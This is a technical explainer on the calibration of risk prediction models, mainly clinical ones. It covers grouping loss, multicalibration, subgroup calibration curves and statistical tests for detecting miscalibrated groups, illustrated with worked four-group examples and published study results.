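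## Measuring errors hidden among people with the same predicted risk

The ICI, the ECE and the running totals all miss individual errors that cancel among people with the same prediction. The grouping loss measures the size of these errors, and a moderately calibrated model is strongly calibrated only if its grouping loss is zero.

### Splitting the squared error

A person's error, p̂ − p\*, has two parts. The distance from the prediction to the calibration curve, p̂ − g(p̂), is the same for everyone with that prediction. The distance from the curve to the person's own true risk, g(p̂) − p\*, varies from person to person. Squaring their sum gives the two squares plus a cross term, 2(p̂ − g(p̂))(g(p̂) − p\*). Among people with the same prediction, p̂ − g(p̂) is constant and g(p̂) − p\* averages zero, because g(p̂) is the mean of their true risks. The cross term therefore averages zero too,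 which leaves

E(p̂ − p\*)² = E(p̂ − g(p̂))² + E(g(p̂) − p\*)²

The calibration loss E(p̂ − g(p̂))² is the mean squared distance of the calibration curve from the diagonal. The grouping loss E(g(p̂) − p\*)² is the variance of the true risks among people with the same prediction, averaged over all predictions. The calibration loss is zero for a moderately calibrated model, and both losses are zero for a strongly calibrated one.

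For the model that predicts 15% for groups A and B and 70% for C and D:

| Group | Predicted risk | Event rate at that prediction | True risk | (p̂ − g)² | (g − p\*)² | (p̂ − p\*)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 20% | 10% | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| B | 15% | 20% | 30% | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.0225 |
| C | 70% | 60% | 50% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| D | 70% | 60% | 70% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Average | | | | 0.00625 | 0.01 | 0.01625 |

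The split holds for averages but not for individuals. In group D, the two parts are 10 percentage points each but have opposite signs, so they cancel and the prediction is exactly right.

True risks are unknown in practice, but the same two losses are part of a quantity that anyone can calculate. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the prediction and the 0/1 outcome. Outcomes vary at random around the true risk with variance p\*(1 − p\*), so

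E(Y − p̂)² = calibration loss + grouping loss + E p\*(1 − p\*)

In the four groups, the random part is 0.19, and the Brier score is 0.00625 + 0.01 + 0.19 = 0.20625. Even a model that gave everyone their true risk would score 0.19. A Brier score of 0.15 could therefore come from an ideal model or a poor one, as *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) points out.

What counts as random depends on the predictors. The model that uses only diabetes gives risks of 20% and 60%. Its Brier score is 0.20, as is that of the points score, which also uses smoking and blood pressure. The points score has a grouping loss of 0.01. The diabetes model has none, because 20% and 60% are the true risks given diabetes alone, so the same 0.01 counts as randomness. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) is mainly about this dependence on information,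 and proves the three-way split for every proper scoring rule, including the logarithmic one used to train most classifiers.

According to *Calibrating sufficiently* (Tasche, 2021), Murphy and Winkler observed in 1977 that error can remain when calibration loss is zero, and Kull and Flach coined the term "grouping loss" for this error in 2014. Kull and Flach also wrote grouping loss as a conditional variance, which they estimated by local regression to judge how far one could rely on a calibrated score as a substitute for the true probability.

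### Why recalibration and outcomes are not enough

Recalibration cannot separate people who share a prediction. The best it can do is replace p̂ with g(p̂), which here changes predictions of 15% and 70% to 20% and 60%. Calibration loss then falls to zero, but grouping loss stays at 0.01. Recalibration can also raise the grouping loss if it gives the same prediction to groups with different event rates. For example, predicting 40% for everyone raises it to 0.05.

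Charpentier and Fernandes Machado conclude that only a score that keeps more of the information in the predictors can reduce grouping loss. Tasche reports that Kull and Flach's advice was to "train a new model". Tasche also warns that the common practice of building a score and then calibrating it can lose accuracy unless the score ranks people in the same order as their true risks.

Outcomes alone don't reveal the loss because each person has only one. Suppose that 1,000 people have a predicted risk of 20%. About 200 of them will have the event if everyone's true risk is 20%, and also if half have a true risk of 10% and half 30%. If each person had two independent outcomes, both would be events for 4% of people in the uniform group and 5% in the mixed one. The difference of 0.01 is the variance of the true risks in the mixed group. Perez-Lebel and colleagues mention a similar exception,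 in which several annotators label the same image. But death within 30 days can be observed only once per patient, so an analyst has to compare different people by their characteristics.

### A lower bound from the predictors

Perez-Lebel and colleagues published what they describe as the first estimator of grouping loss for standard settings. The method sorts people with similar predictions into bins, typically 15. Within each bin, a decision tree fitted to half of the data divides people by their characteristics into regions with different event rates. The analyst then measures the regions' event rates in the other half, because the regions always differ in the data used to fit the tree. The variance of these rates around the bin's overall rate is a first estimate of the bin's grouping loss.

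This estimate is too high for two reasons. Chance makes the observed rates differ even when the true ones are equal, so the method subtracts

Σⱼ (nⱼ/n) · μ̂ⱼ(1 − μ̂ⱼ)/(nⱼ − 1) − ĉ(1 − ĉ)/(n − 1)

where region j has nⱼ of the bin's n people and an observed event rate of μ̂ⱼ, and ĉ is the rate in the whole bin. Suppose that a bin contains equal numbers of smokers and non-smokers, with observed rates of 30% and 10%. The first estimate is 0.01. With 100 people in each region the corrected value is 0.0093, but with ten in each it is only 0.0018.

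A bin also contains people with slightly different predictions, whose risks would differ even without grouping loss. To remove this effect, the method fits a smooth calibration curve and subtracts the curve's variance within each bin.

The result is a lower bound, because people within a region can still differ in true risk. In the four-group example, splitting the people with a 20% prediction by smoking recovers the full 0.01. If the data contain only a proxy for smoking, one region might be three-quarters smokers and the other one-quarter. The regional rates would then be 25% and 15%, and the estimate would be 0.0025, a quarter of the true value. In simulations with a known grouping loss, the bound was close to the true value once the regions were fine enough, while the uncorrected estimate was far too high. Perez-Lebel and colleagues suggest aiming for about a dozen people per region.

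They applied the method to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. Most of the networks had substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 pictures of objects in forms such as paintings, toys and tattoos. One network, ConvNeXt Tiny, had an almost perfect calibration curve after recalibration but was strongly overconfident on some kinds of image and underconfident on others. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Similarly, a language model that sorted questions by topic showed grouping loss on five topics it had not been trained on but no sign of it on the five it had. These models date from 2022 or earlier, and a lower bound near zero doesn't prove that the loss is small. Still, the pattern is a reason for caution in medicine, where hospitals often use a model on patients unlike those in its development sample.

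*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* describes a more direct method for cases where a powerful reference model is available. The analyst treats the reference model's predictions as the true risks and averages their squared distance from the calibrated predictions. The resulting estimate is no longer a lower bound on the grouping loss. If the reference model's errors are typically 10 percentage points and unrelated to anything else, they add 0.01 to the estimate, which equals the grouping loss of the four groups.

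### What the estimate says about decisions

In 2025, Perez-Lebel and colleagues connected the estimator to treatment decisions. Besides an upper limit on the net benefit lost through grouping loss, they derived a lower one. For people with a calibrated prediction p and variance V of true risks, the loss per person is at least

(V − V₀) / (1 − t), or zero if this is negative

where V₀ is p(t − p) if p is below the threshold t, and (1 − p)(p − t) otherwise. V₀ is the largest variance that need not cost anything, because everyone's true risk could still be on the same side of the threshold as the prediction. It shrinks to zero as p approaches t. For people with a prediction of 20% in the four-group example, V is 0.01. At a threshold of 25%, V₀ is also 0.01, so the guaranteed loss is zero. At a threshold of 20%, the loss must be between 0.0125 and 0.0625. The actual loss is 0.0625, since doctors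 treat everyone in group A unnecessarily.

To estimate the loss in practice, they took the midpoint between the two limits. In their hate-speech experiments, this estimate explained about half of the variation in how much retraining methods gained over recalibration (r² ≈ 0.5). Calibration error, the Brier score and the AUROC each explained at most a tenth (r² ≤ 0.1). The gains were usually larger than predicted, as expected, because the estimator captures only part of the grouping loss.

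One can also use the tree's regions to correct predictions, by replacing each one with the event rate among people with a similar prediction in the same region. This corrects smokers and non-smokers separately if the tree has split them. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found that this method improved predictions less than retraining but took far less computing time. Stacked boosted trees, the slowest alternative, took about ten million times as long as simple recalibration.

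### Calibration curves within subgroups

Medical researchers more often choose the groups themselves and draw a calibration curve for each. For the model that predicts 20% and 60%, the smokers' curve is 10 percentage points above the diagonal and the non-smokers' curve is 10 points below it. If the grouping variable is one of the model's predictors, the variance between the curves at the same predicted risk is a lower bound on grouping loss, as with the tree's regions. The curves can differ even for a strongly calibrated model if the model doesn't use the grouping variable.

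A model adjusted to a whole population can still misestimate risk for groups within it. In *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations*, researchers in Singapore recalibrated the Pooled Cohort Equations, which had overestimated risk among Chinese and Malay people. Calibration improved, but in one of two cohorts the recalibrated equations still misestimated risk for Chinese men and women and for Malay women. *Prediction performance and fairness heterogeneity in cardiovascular risk models* analyzed heart-risk scores in three datasets with millions of people and found calibration consistently worse at the extremes of age and in people with certain conditions, such as heart failure.

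The best model can also depend on the group. *Evaluation of Diabetes Risk Models Applied to the Prediction of Incident Dysglycaemia* compares four models in three cohorts after adjusting each model's intercept and slope to each cohort. FINDRISK had a lower ICI than DESIR among African migrants (1.2 versus 2.2 percentage points) and in a Swedish cohort (0.5 versus 2.3). The order reversed in middle-aged people from Soweto, where DESIR was the best of the four models at 1.2 and FINDRISK was the worst. Because these are separate cohorts rather than subgroups of one sample, differences in measurement and follow-up may explain part of the reversal.

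*Against reflexive recalibration* objects to correcting such errors without asking what caused them. The original Framingham model of coronary heart disease overestimated risk in Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women. Researchers recalibrated it by substituting each group's own average risk factors and event rate, but did not discuss why the predictions had been wrong. The cause matters because, if the error came from a difference in how clinics measured a risk factor, the correction will stop working when the measurement changes.

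Dividing people into finer groups soon leaves too few in each to measure calibration reliably. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 160,016 visits to an emergency department in Boston, split equally between training and testing. Of these visits, 29.5% ended in admission, and only 427 were by American Indian or Alaska Native patients. If those 427 visits were spread evenly over the two halves of the data, two genders and ten bands of predicted risk, each cell would contain about 11 visits, and chance alone would typically move its admission rate by 14 percentage points. Chance also inflates the measured calibration error of small groups, which makes them hard to compare with large ones.

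### Multicalibration

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed a standard between moderate and strong calibration. The analyst specifies a collection of groups, which may overlap, and a model is multicalibrated if it is approximately calibrated within each group. Precisely, for a tolerance α, it must be possible to set aside at most a fraction α of each group so that, for every predicted risk v, the average true risk of the remaining members with that prediction is within α of v.

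This is approximate moderate calibration if the only group is the whole population, and approximate strong calibration if every covariate pattern is a group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues consider large collections between these extremes, such as all groups defined by fixing the values of four attributes. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are 77,520 such groups, most of which no one would think to check by hand. The groups need not involve race, sex or any other sensitive attribute.

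Their algorithm starts by predicting 50% for everyone, though an analyst can also start from an existing model. It then works as follows:

1. Divide the scale from 0 to 1 into bands of width λ.
2. Take a group and a band, and find the group's members whose predictions are in the band. Skip this cell if it contains less than a fraction αλ of the group.
3. Compare the average prediction in the cell with the event rate.
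4. If they differ by more than the tolerance allows, add the difference to every prediction in the cell, keeping predictions between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no cell needs correction. Several passes may be necessary, because correcting one group can disturb another that overlaps with it.
6. Replace each prediction by the average prediction in its band.

Suppose that the four-group model starts with its predictions of 15% and 70%, and that the collection contains smokers and non-smokers. With exact event rates, three corrections are enough:

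| Cell | Old prediction | New prediction | Mean squared error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers at 15% (group B) | 15% | 30% | 0.0106 |
| Non-smokers at 15% (group A) | 15% | 10% | 0.0100 |
| Non-smokers at 70% (group C) | 70% | 50% | 0 |

The smokers at 70% are group D, whose prediction was already right. If the collection had contained only the groups of people with and without diabetes, the algorithm would have stopped at 20% and 60%, and the grouping loss would have stayed at 0.01.

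The table also shows why the loop must end. Shifting the predictions in a cell by their average error δ lowers the mean squared distance from the true risks by δ² times the cell's share of the population. For group B, that is 0.15² × 0.25 ≈ 0.0056. The mean squared distance is the sum of calibration loss and grouping loss, and it can't fall below zero. If every group contains at least a fraction γ of the population, the algorithm makes at most 16/(α³λγ) corrections, even with some error in the estimated event rates.

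Using the result on new patients requires storing the corrections, a step that the original description of the algorithm leaves out. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All (2024)* describes keeping the corrections in a list and applying them to each new case in the same order.

Data are the larger problem. The loop chooses which cells to correct on the basis of earlier corrections, so it can end up chasing chance patterns in a sample that it uses again and again. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this by adding noise to the event rates and revealing a rate only when the current prediction is clearly wrong. With this protection, the number of people required is of the order of

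log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 · γ^1.5)

The number of groups has little effect on the required sample size, which depends on its logarithm, and the logarithm of 77,520 is only about 11. Computing time, however, grows in proportion to the number of groups. Halving the tolerance α multiplies the required sample size by 45. With α and γ both at 0.1, the formula gives more than 100 million people, ignoring constant factors. That sample size provides a guarantee even in the worst case. Real applications use far fewer people, but without the guarantee.

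Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove that multicalibrating a model increases the mean squared distance between its predictions and the true risks by less than 6α. This bound is reassuring about accuracy only when the tolerance α is very small. With α = 0.01, it permits an increase of 0.06, almost four times the total error of the four-group model. Their stronger argument is that a large change in the predictions must be an improvement.

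### Clinical use and recent evidence

In *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021) adapted the approach to two widely used models, the Pooled Cohort Equations and FRAX, which predicts fractures. They used data from Clalit, an Israeli health organisation. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* reports that the study included about 1.0 million patients for the Pooled Cohort Equations and 1.1 million for FRAX, with subgroups defined by combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. The researchers required at least 5,000 people per subgroup and kept 30% of the data for testing. Recalibration reduced the variance of the observed-to-predicted event ratio across subgroups by 98.8% for the Pooled Cohort Equations and by about 95% for FRAX, without worsening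 discrimination.

Those results concern whether average predicted risk matches average observed risk in each subgroup. This condition, called multiaccuracy, is weaker than calibration at every level of predicted risk within the subgroup. The test data also came from the same population as the training data. Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025) note in *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models* that theory suggested the benefit would persist in other places or periods, but that nobody had tested this empirically.

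In the Boston emergency department, Lett and colleagues compared separate corrections for race and gender with corrections for their combinations, such as Asian women. Across 100 random splits of the data, the average ECE of the combined groups was 0.083 without correction, 0.074 with the separate corrections and 0.065 with the combined ones. At a children's hospital with 22,222 visits, the corresponding values were 0.111, 0.086 and 0.080. The AUROC changed by at most 0.01. To avoid overfitting, the algorithm ignored groups with less than 0.1% of the sample, so patients in the smallest groups may have benefited least.

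The largest comparison is less encouraging. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on five tabular datasets and 1,700 times on images and text. They defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each dataset and looked at the group with the largest calibration error. They also tried isotonic regression, an ordinary recalibration method that fits a curve that never falls. Some of their results, using a smoothed version of the ECE, were:

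| Model and data | No correction | Isotonic regression | Original multicalibration algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, medical survey | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 |
| Naive Bayes, medical survey | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 |
| DistilBERT, online comments | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| ResNet-56, product reviews | 0.094 | 0.078 | 0.047 |

Multicalibration brought little or no improvement to neural networks, random forests and logistic regression on four of the five tabular datasets. On the fifth, a mortgage dataset, it reduced the worst group's error by 0.03 to 0.07. It helped in five of six experiments with images and text. In one of these, on microscope images of tissue, the worst group's error fell from 0.07 to 0.02.

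Isotonic regression treats everyone with the same prediction alike, so it cannot remove grouping loss. Where it does as well as multicalibration, the worst group's error was probably ordinary miscalibration shared with everyone else. The product reviews seem to show real differences between groups. *Measuring multi-calibration (2025)* has a similar example from a US census survey, in which isotonic regression lowered a measure of miscalibration across groups from about 0.05 to 0.03.

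Multicalibration also uses data that could have been used to train a better model. On the mortgage data, achieving the lowest worst-group error required holding back 40% of the training data and lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points. On the medical survey, the original algorithm's best results were identical for all six types of model, presumably because the best setting used all the data for the correction loop and none to train the model. But 10 to 20 hand-picked groups are a mild test, so Hansen and colleagues' results don't rule out large errors in the finer groups that multicalibration was proposed to address.

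Researchers in 2026 tried to improve both the algorithm and the choice of groups. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration (2026)* attributes part of the practical difficulty to repeatedly rounding predictions into bands. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models (2026)* estimates the probability that a language model's answer is correct, and groups answers by features of the model's written reasoning as well as by topic. Adding the reasoning groups lowered the Brier score on new questions in all four datasets but did not consistently reduce calibration errors within topics.

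## Testing whether a model fails for some group of people

Showing that a model is wrong for some group of people takes less data than measuring how large its errors are. Statisticians do this with a hypothesis test, in which they assume the model is right (the null hypothesis) and reject that assumption if it would make the observed outcomes very unlikely. At the usual 5% level, a test wrongly rejects a correct model 5% of the time. The test's power is the chance that it rejects a wrong model.

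### The Hosmer–Lemeshow test

The standard test of calibration dates from 1980. The analyst sorts the patients by predicted risk, cuts them into ten groups of equal size, and compares the number of events in each group with the number that the model predicts:

HL = Σ (O_g − E_g)² / V_g

Group g adds (O_g − E_g)²/V_g to the total, where O_g is the observed number of events, E_g is the sum of the predicted risks, and V_g is the sum of p̂(1 − p̂), which is the variance of O_g if the predictions are right. If 100 patients all have a predicted risk of 20% and 28 of them have the event, their group adds (28 − 20)²/16 = 4. For a correct model checked on new patients, the total approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with ten degrees of freedom, so it exceeds 18.3 about 5% of the time.

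Hosmer and Lemeshow grouped patients because continuous predictors give almost every patient a unique covariate pattern, and the older chi-squared tests are unreliable when each cell contains one person. *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (Ebrahim, 2026) describes the drawbacks of grouping. Each extra group adds a degree of freedom, and the resulting noise grows faster than the information about the error. The test result can also depend on the number of groups, as it did in a cohort of 70,000 hospital patients.

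Another problem is that in a large enough sample, the test rejects almost any real model. Suppose every patient has a predicted risk of 20% and a true risk of 21%. With 1,000 patients, this error raises the expected total from 10 to about 11, which increases the chance of rejection only slightly. With 100,000 patients, it raises the expected total to about 73, and the test almost always rejects the model.

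Ebrahim proposes a different test, EDGE, which keeps the groups but looks only for a few typical shapes of error. A model's errors usually have the same direction in neighbouring risk groups, so they tend to form a smooth curve. EDGE measures how closely the errors follow a tilt, a bend or a double bend, plus an overall shift when the model is tested on new patients. Using more groups therefore adds no degrees of freedom. Over 158 simulated scenarios with misspecified models, EDGE's power was on average 6 percentage points higher than that of the Hosmer–Lemeshow test with ten groups. It was 46 points lower when the calibration curve oscillated or had other rough errors, which smooth shapes can't fit.

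If a model fails only strong calibration, neither test can detect the failure, because both use only predictions and outcomes. However large the sample, they reject the four-group model that predicts 20% for A and B and 60% for C and D no more often than they reject a perfect model. The same is true of the Brownian-motion test for running totals and of tests of the calibration intercept and slope.

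### Pooling the errors of similar patients

Le Cessie and van Houwelingen published a test in 1991 that also uses the covariates. For each patient, it averages the prediction errors y − p̂ of patients with similar characteristics, giving the most similar ones the most weight. If the model is right, these averages are close to zero. The test statistic combines their squares, so positive and negative averages don't cancel. In the four-group example, the averages are about +0.10 for smokers and −0.10 for non-smokers.

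As expected, the le Cessie–van Houwelingen test had more power than EDGE in 19 of the 27 scenarios in Ebrahim's simulations where the model omitted an interaction. EDGE did at least as well in 18 of the 21 scenarios where the model omitted a squared term, an omission that bends the calibration curve. The le Cessie–van Houwelingen test is also slow because it compares every patient with every other. In its published form, it took 21 minutes for 5,000 patients, while EDGE took 14 milliseconds. Having many predictors also makes the test harder to use, because few patients resemble each other in all of them.

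*Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) reports another simulation, which measured how often tests detect miscalibration of a known size. The rates below combine different models, scenarios and validation sample sizes.

| Test | Uses covariates | Detection at a true ICI of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Le Cessie–van Houwelingen | Yes | 56% |
| EDGE, ten groups | No | 40% |
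| Hosmer–Lemeshow | No | 35% |

An average error of 1 percentage point therefore often goes undetected. At a true ICI of 0.05, EDGE detected the error in about 98% of cases, and the Hosmer–Lemeshow test in about 94%. Ebrahim developed EDGE and the software that ran all the tests, but registered the analysis plan in advance, and someone else developed the test with the highest detection rate. Part of that test's lead probably comes from detecting errors that cancel out among people with the same prediction, which the ICI does not measure.

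### Searching for the badly calibrated group

Feng and colleagues train models to find people whose risk seems wrong, and then test the finding on other people. For a tolerance δ, let the badly calibrated group be

A_δ = {x : |p̂(x) − p\*(x)| > δ}

The null hypothesis is that this group makes up at most a fraction ε of the population. In the main version of the test, ε is zero, so a group of any nonzero size violates the null hypothesis.

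The tolerance addresses the objection that tests on large samples reject models for trivial errors. If δ is 5 percentage points, a model that is off by 1 point for everyone satisfies the null hypothesis, and a larger sample makes rejection less likely. However, someone has to choose δ, and the choice should depend on how large an error must be to matter for treatment.

The version of the test that looks for underestimated risks works as follows:

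1. Take an audit sample of people whose data did not go into the risk model, and split it into a training part and a test part.
2. On the training part, fit several models that predict each person's error, y − p̂, from their characteristics and their predicted risk. Feng and colleagues used random forests and a flexible form of logistic regression (kernel logistic regression), each with several settings.
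3. Use each error model to calculate a predicted error ĝ for everyone in the test part, and sort these people from the largest predicted underestimate to the smallest.
4. Go down the list and keep a running total of (y − p̂ − δ) · ĝ, stopping when ĝ is no longer positive.
5. Find the highest point that any of the running totals reaches. Divided by the size of the test part, this is the test statistic.
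6. Give everyone in the test part an artificial outcome, which is an event with probability p̂ + δ, and repeat steps 4 and 5. Do this many times.
7. Reject the null hypothesis if the real statistic is higher than 95% of the artificial ones.

If the error models have found a group with underestimated risks, its members are near the top of the list. The running total climbs at first, then levels off or falls once the list reaches people whose risks are within the tolerance.

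Step 6 uses p̂ + δ because that is the highest true risk the null hypothesis allows, which makes it the worst case. If each person draws a random number between 0 and 1 and has the event when the number is below their risk, raising the risks can only add events. Since ĝ is positive, each added event raises the total. Any other model that satisfies the null hypothesis is therefore rejected at most 5% of the time. The artificial statistics take the maximum over all error models and stopping points, so they already account for the search. The 5% limit holds for any sample size, even with poor error models, although these reduce the test's power.

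Suppose an audit of the four-group model, with its predictions of 20% and 60%, uses a sample of 2,000 people, half of whom form the test part. Suppose also that an error model has learned that the predicted risks for smokers are 10 points too low. The test part contains about 500 smokers, who have about 250 events, while the model predicts 200. With a tolerance of 5 points, the null hypothesis allows up to 225 expected events. If 225 were expected, the count would exceed about 242 only 5% of the time. The test therefore rejects the model in about four out of five such audits, whereas the Hosmer–Lemeshow test would reject it in one out of 20.

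Several extensions use the same idea. To require a minimum group size ε, the analyst considers only stopping points that select more than that share of people. To look for errors in both directions, the analyst sorts people by the absolute size of the predicted error, which makes the critical value somewhat stricter than necessary. To avoid setting part of the audit sample aside for training, the analyst can use cross-validation, for example by dividing the sample into four parts and predicting the errors in each with models trained on the other three. The false-alarm guarantee then holds only approximately, in large samples, but in a simulation with 100 repetitions per setting, the test kept to its intended false-alarm rate even with 100 people.

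Feng and colleagues also prove a lower limit on power that depends on the number of error models only through its logarithm, so trying many different models lowers this limit only slightly. The result also suggests using just enough data to train the models adequately and keeping the rest for the test.

A rejection alone doesn't show which group the model fails for. Feng and colleagues suggest plotting the running totals. An early peak points to a small group, and a steep climb points to large errors. They also shuffle one variable at a time and see how far the test statistic falls, which shows which variables distinguish the people whose predictions are badly calibrated.

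### Simulations and hospital data

Feng and colleagues simulated people with ten characteristics, only four of which affected the risk. For most people, the log odds were a weighted sum of three of those four. For the 9% of people in one corner of the data, the log odds depended only on the fourth. The researchers audited a logistic regression that assumed the same straight-line effects for everyone and a random forest that could in principle learn the exception.

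Their test had the highest power in every setting. Tests that sort people only by predicted risk, such as the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, had the lowest. A test that grouped people by predicted error and compared observed with expected events in each group had more power than those, but in some settings only half as much as tests based on sums of errors. The best error model depended on the model being audited. A random forest was usually best at finding the errors of the logistic regression, but it was poor at finding those of another random forest, which had already used most of the patterns that such a method can find. Kernel logistic regression was better at finding the random forest's errors.

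These simulations are not a hard test of finding small groups, because both models had large errors for many people. Fitting one formula to everyone distorted the logistic regression's predictions outside the 9% corner as well as inside it. Its error exceeded 2.5 percentage points for 60% of people, 5 points for 50% and 7.5 points for 30%. For the random forest, those shares were 80%, 50% and 30%.

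The best-known application appears only in the 2023 preprint. Feng and colleagues trained a random forest on 250,000 patients at Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital to predict death within a year, and audited it on 4,000, 6,000 or 8,000 others. They repeated this 40 times with different random selections, using a tolerance of 2.5 points and searching only for groups defined by demographic variables and predicted risk. The test gave strong evidence that the model underestimated some patients' risk and little evidence that it overestimated anyone's. The rejection rate for underestimation reached 100%, more than five times that of the other methods. Age and predicted risk mattered most, and calibration curves by age showed that the underestimated patients were under 60 and had predicted risks above 40%.

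In the version published in 2024, Feng and colleagues replaced this example with two others and used a tolerance of 5 points. The first model predicted unplanned readmission within 30 days, and was trained on 22,000 patients of the same hospital and audited on 2,000 to 8,000. It overestimated risk, apparently for a small group, and the most informative variables were the predicted risk and the patient's number of contacts with the hospital. The second model, a neural network, classified online comments as toxic or not. It underestimated the probability of toxicity for many comments, and the most informative variables were the predicted probability and whether the comment concerned black identities.

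True risks are unknown in real data, so a high rejection rate alone doesn't prove that a test is powerful. But the calibration curves support the findings, since they show the same errors directly.

### Which kind of error?

The remedy depends on the kind of error. Ebrahim, El-Kotory and Hussein (2026), in *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough*, published a procedure in October 2026 that assigns a model's errors to four parts:

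| Part | Error | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | Risks too high or too low overall | Change the intercept |
| Slope | Risks too extreme or too modest | Change the intercept and slope |
| Curve shape ("link") | Calibration curve bends | Flexible recalibration |
| Covariates | Errors differ among people with the same predicted risk | Revise the model |

Each part has its own tests, which multiply each prediction error by a weight and add up the results. The intercept test gives everyone the same weight. The slope test weights people by the log odds of their predicted risk, and the curve-shape tests weight them by squares, cubes and other curved functions of those log odds. The covariate tests use curved functions and products of the patients' characteristics. Before using any of these weights, the procedure removes whatever the earlier parts could explain, so that an error of one kind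 doesn't also count as another.

In simulations with correct models and new patients, running all the tests separately wrongly flagged at least one part in 16% to 18% of samples. To limit these false alarms, the procedure runs a combined test on each of the fifteen possible sets of the four parts. It flags a part as faulty only if the test rejects every set that contains it. Suppose that the curve shape and covariate parts are free of error. To flag either of them, the procedure must reject the set of just those two, which happens only 5% of the time. The critical values come from simulating the outcomes 999 times under the assumption that the model's predictions are right.

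With this rule, the false-alarm rate for correct models was 3.7% in samples of 500 new patients and 5.1% in samples of 1,000. For models that omitted an interaction, a U-shaped effect or a threshold effect, the procedure identified the covariate part in 87% to 100% of samples of 1,000. Its overall test detected these errors in 96% to 100% of samples, compared with 46% to 58% for the Hosmer–Lemeshow test. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test presumably detected some of them because they also bent the calibration curve. When the predicted risks were all too high or all too low, the procedure recommended the right remedy in 92% of samples.

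The procedure was less accurate for models with a slope error. It always identified the slope error, but it also flagged the curve shape in a third of samples and the covariates in 14%. Ebrahim and colleagues consider most of the curve-shape findings real, because a large slope error also bends the curve of actual against predicted risk. The covariate findings were false alarms, and their rate exceeded the intended 5%. The guarantee applies to large samples and small errors, and a large error of one kind can distort the tests for another. The Holm and Bonferroni corrections, which are much simpler ways to allow for several tests, controlled false alarms equally well and led to the right remedy slightly more often (85% to 86% of samples, compared with 83%).

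An example with intensive care patients shows what the covariate part can add to a calibration curve. Ebrahim and colleagues developed a model of death in hospital on patients with acute illnesses and checked it on 4,130 with chronic ones. It predicted that 40% would die, but only 10.4% did. The procedure detected errors in the intercept and the slope. They then split the chronic patients at random and repeated the check on one half. This time it detected an error only in the intercept, which they corrected. On the other half, the corrected model's calibration curve was close to the diagonal, but the procedure now detected an error in the covariate part (p = 0.001). The first check had missed this error because its critical values were too strict. They were based on outcomes simulated from the inflated predictions, and outcomes vary much more around a risk of 40% than around one of 10%.

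### What a test can establish

A rejection is evidence that the model is wrong for someone, provided that the data are sound, because errors in the records can also cause rejections. When Ebrahim and colleagues multiplied one covariate by four or eight in about 1% of the records of a correct model, the procedure wrongly named a part in 46% to 65% of samples. A version designed to resist such errors reduced this to between 22% and 42%. If the audit uses a variable that the model doesn't, a rejection may reveal a real problem for the people concerned, but it doesn't contradict strong calibration, which concerns only the model's own predictors.

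A rejection also doesn't show why the model is wrong. Ebrahim and colleagues repeatedly split 40 burn centres into two random halves, developed a model of death on one half and tested it on the other. The procedure flagged the covariate part in 70% of 20 splits, and in 75% for a more elaborate model. In simulations where the models had the correct form, it still flagged the covariate part 17% and 45% of the time, because each model's coefficients were estimated from only about 75 deaths. These were not false alarms, since poorly estimated coefficients do give wrong risks, but the remedy is more data rather than a different formula.

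Failing to reject a model is much weaker evidence than rejecting it. In the other 30% of divisions of the burn centres, the procedure did not reject the simpler model, even though the overall pattern showed that it was faulty. In Ebrahim's simulation, some models failed a first test, were recalibrated and then passed EDGE. Only about half of these were adequately calibrated.

Small groups are particularly easy to miss. Ebrahim and colleagues give a formula for the number of people needed to detect an average error of δ with 80% power:

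n ≥ 7.85 · E[p̂(1 − p̂)] / δ²

Detecting an error of 5 percentage points in a group with predicted risks near 20% takes about 500 people from that group. If the group makes up 2% of patients, the audit needs about 25,000 patients in total, even if the analyst knows in advance which group to check.

With continuous predictors, no sample is large enough to certify strong calibration without further assumptions. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) considers intervals that contain a person's true risk 90% of the time, averaged over people, in every possible population. When no two people have exactly the same predictor values, these intervals must be very wide, however large the sample. Their average width is at least 90 percentage points if everyone's true risk is 50%, and at least 75 if it is 20%.

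Very different populations can produce data that look the same. Suppose everyone in one population has a true risk of 20%. In another, a fifth of people have a risk of 100% and the rest have a risk of zero, but the two groups are so finely mixed that knowing one person's outcome doesn't help predict anyone else's. If no two people have exactly the same predictor values, samples from the two populations look alike. A model that predicts 20% for everyone is strongly calibrated in the first population and wrong about everyone in the second. A test that rejects this model 5% of the time in the first population can reject it little more often in the second.

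*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) studies the corresponding problem for prediction intervals. Standard methods can guarantee 90% coverage on average over a population, but not for every individual, so the paper looks for intermediate guarantees. According to Barber's summary of the results, even requiring the right coverage in every sufficiently large group limits how short the intervals can be. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) still describes these limits as fundamental and lists recent attempts to work with relaxed guarantees.

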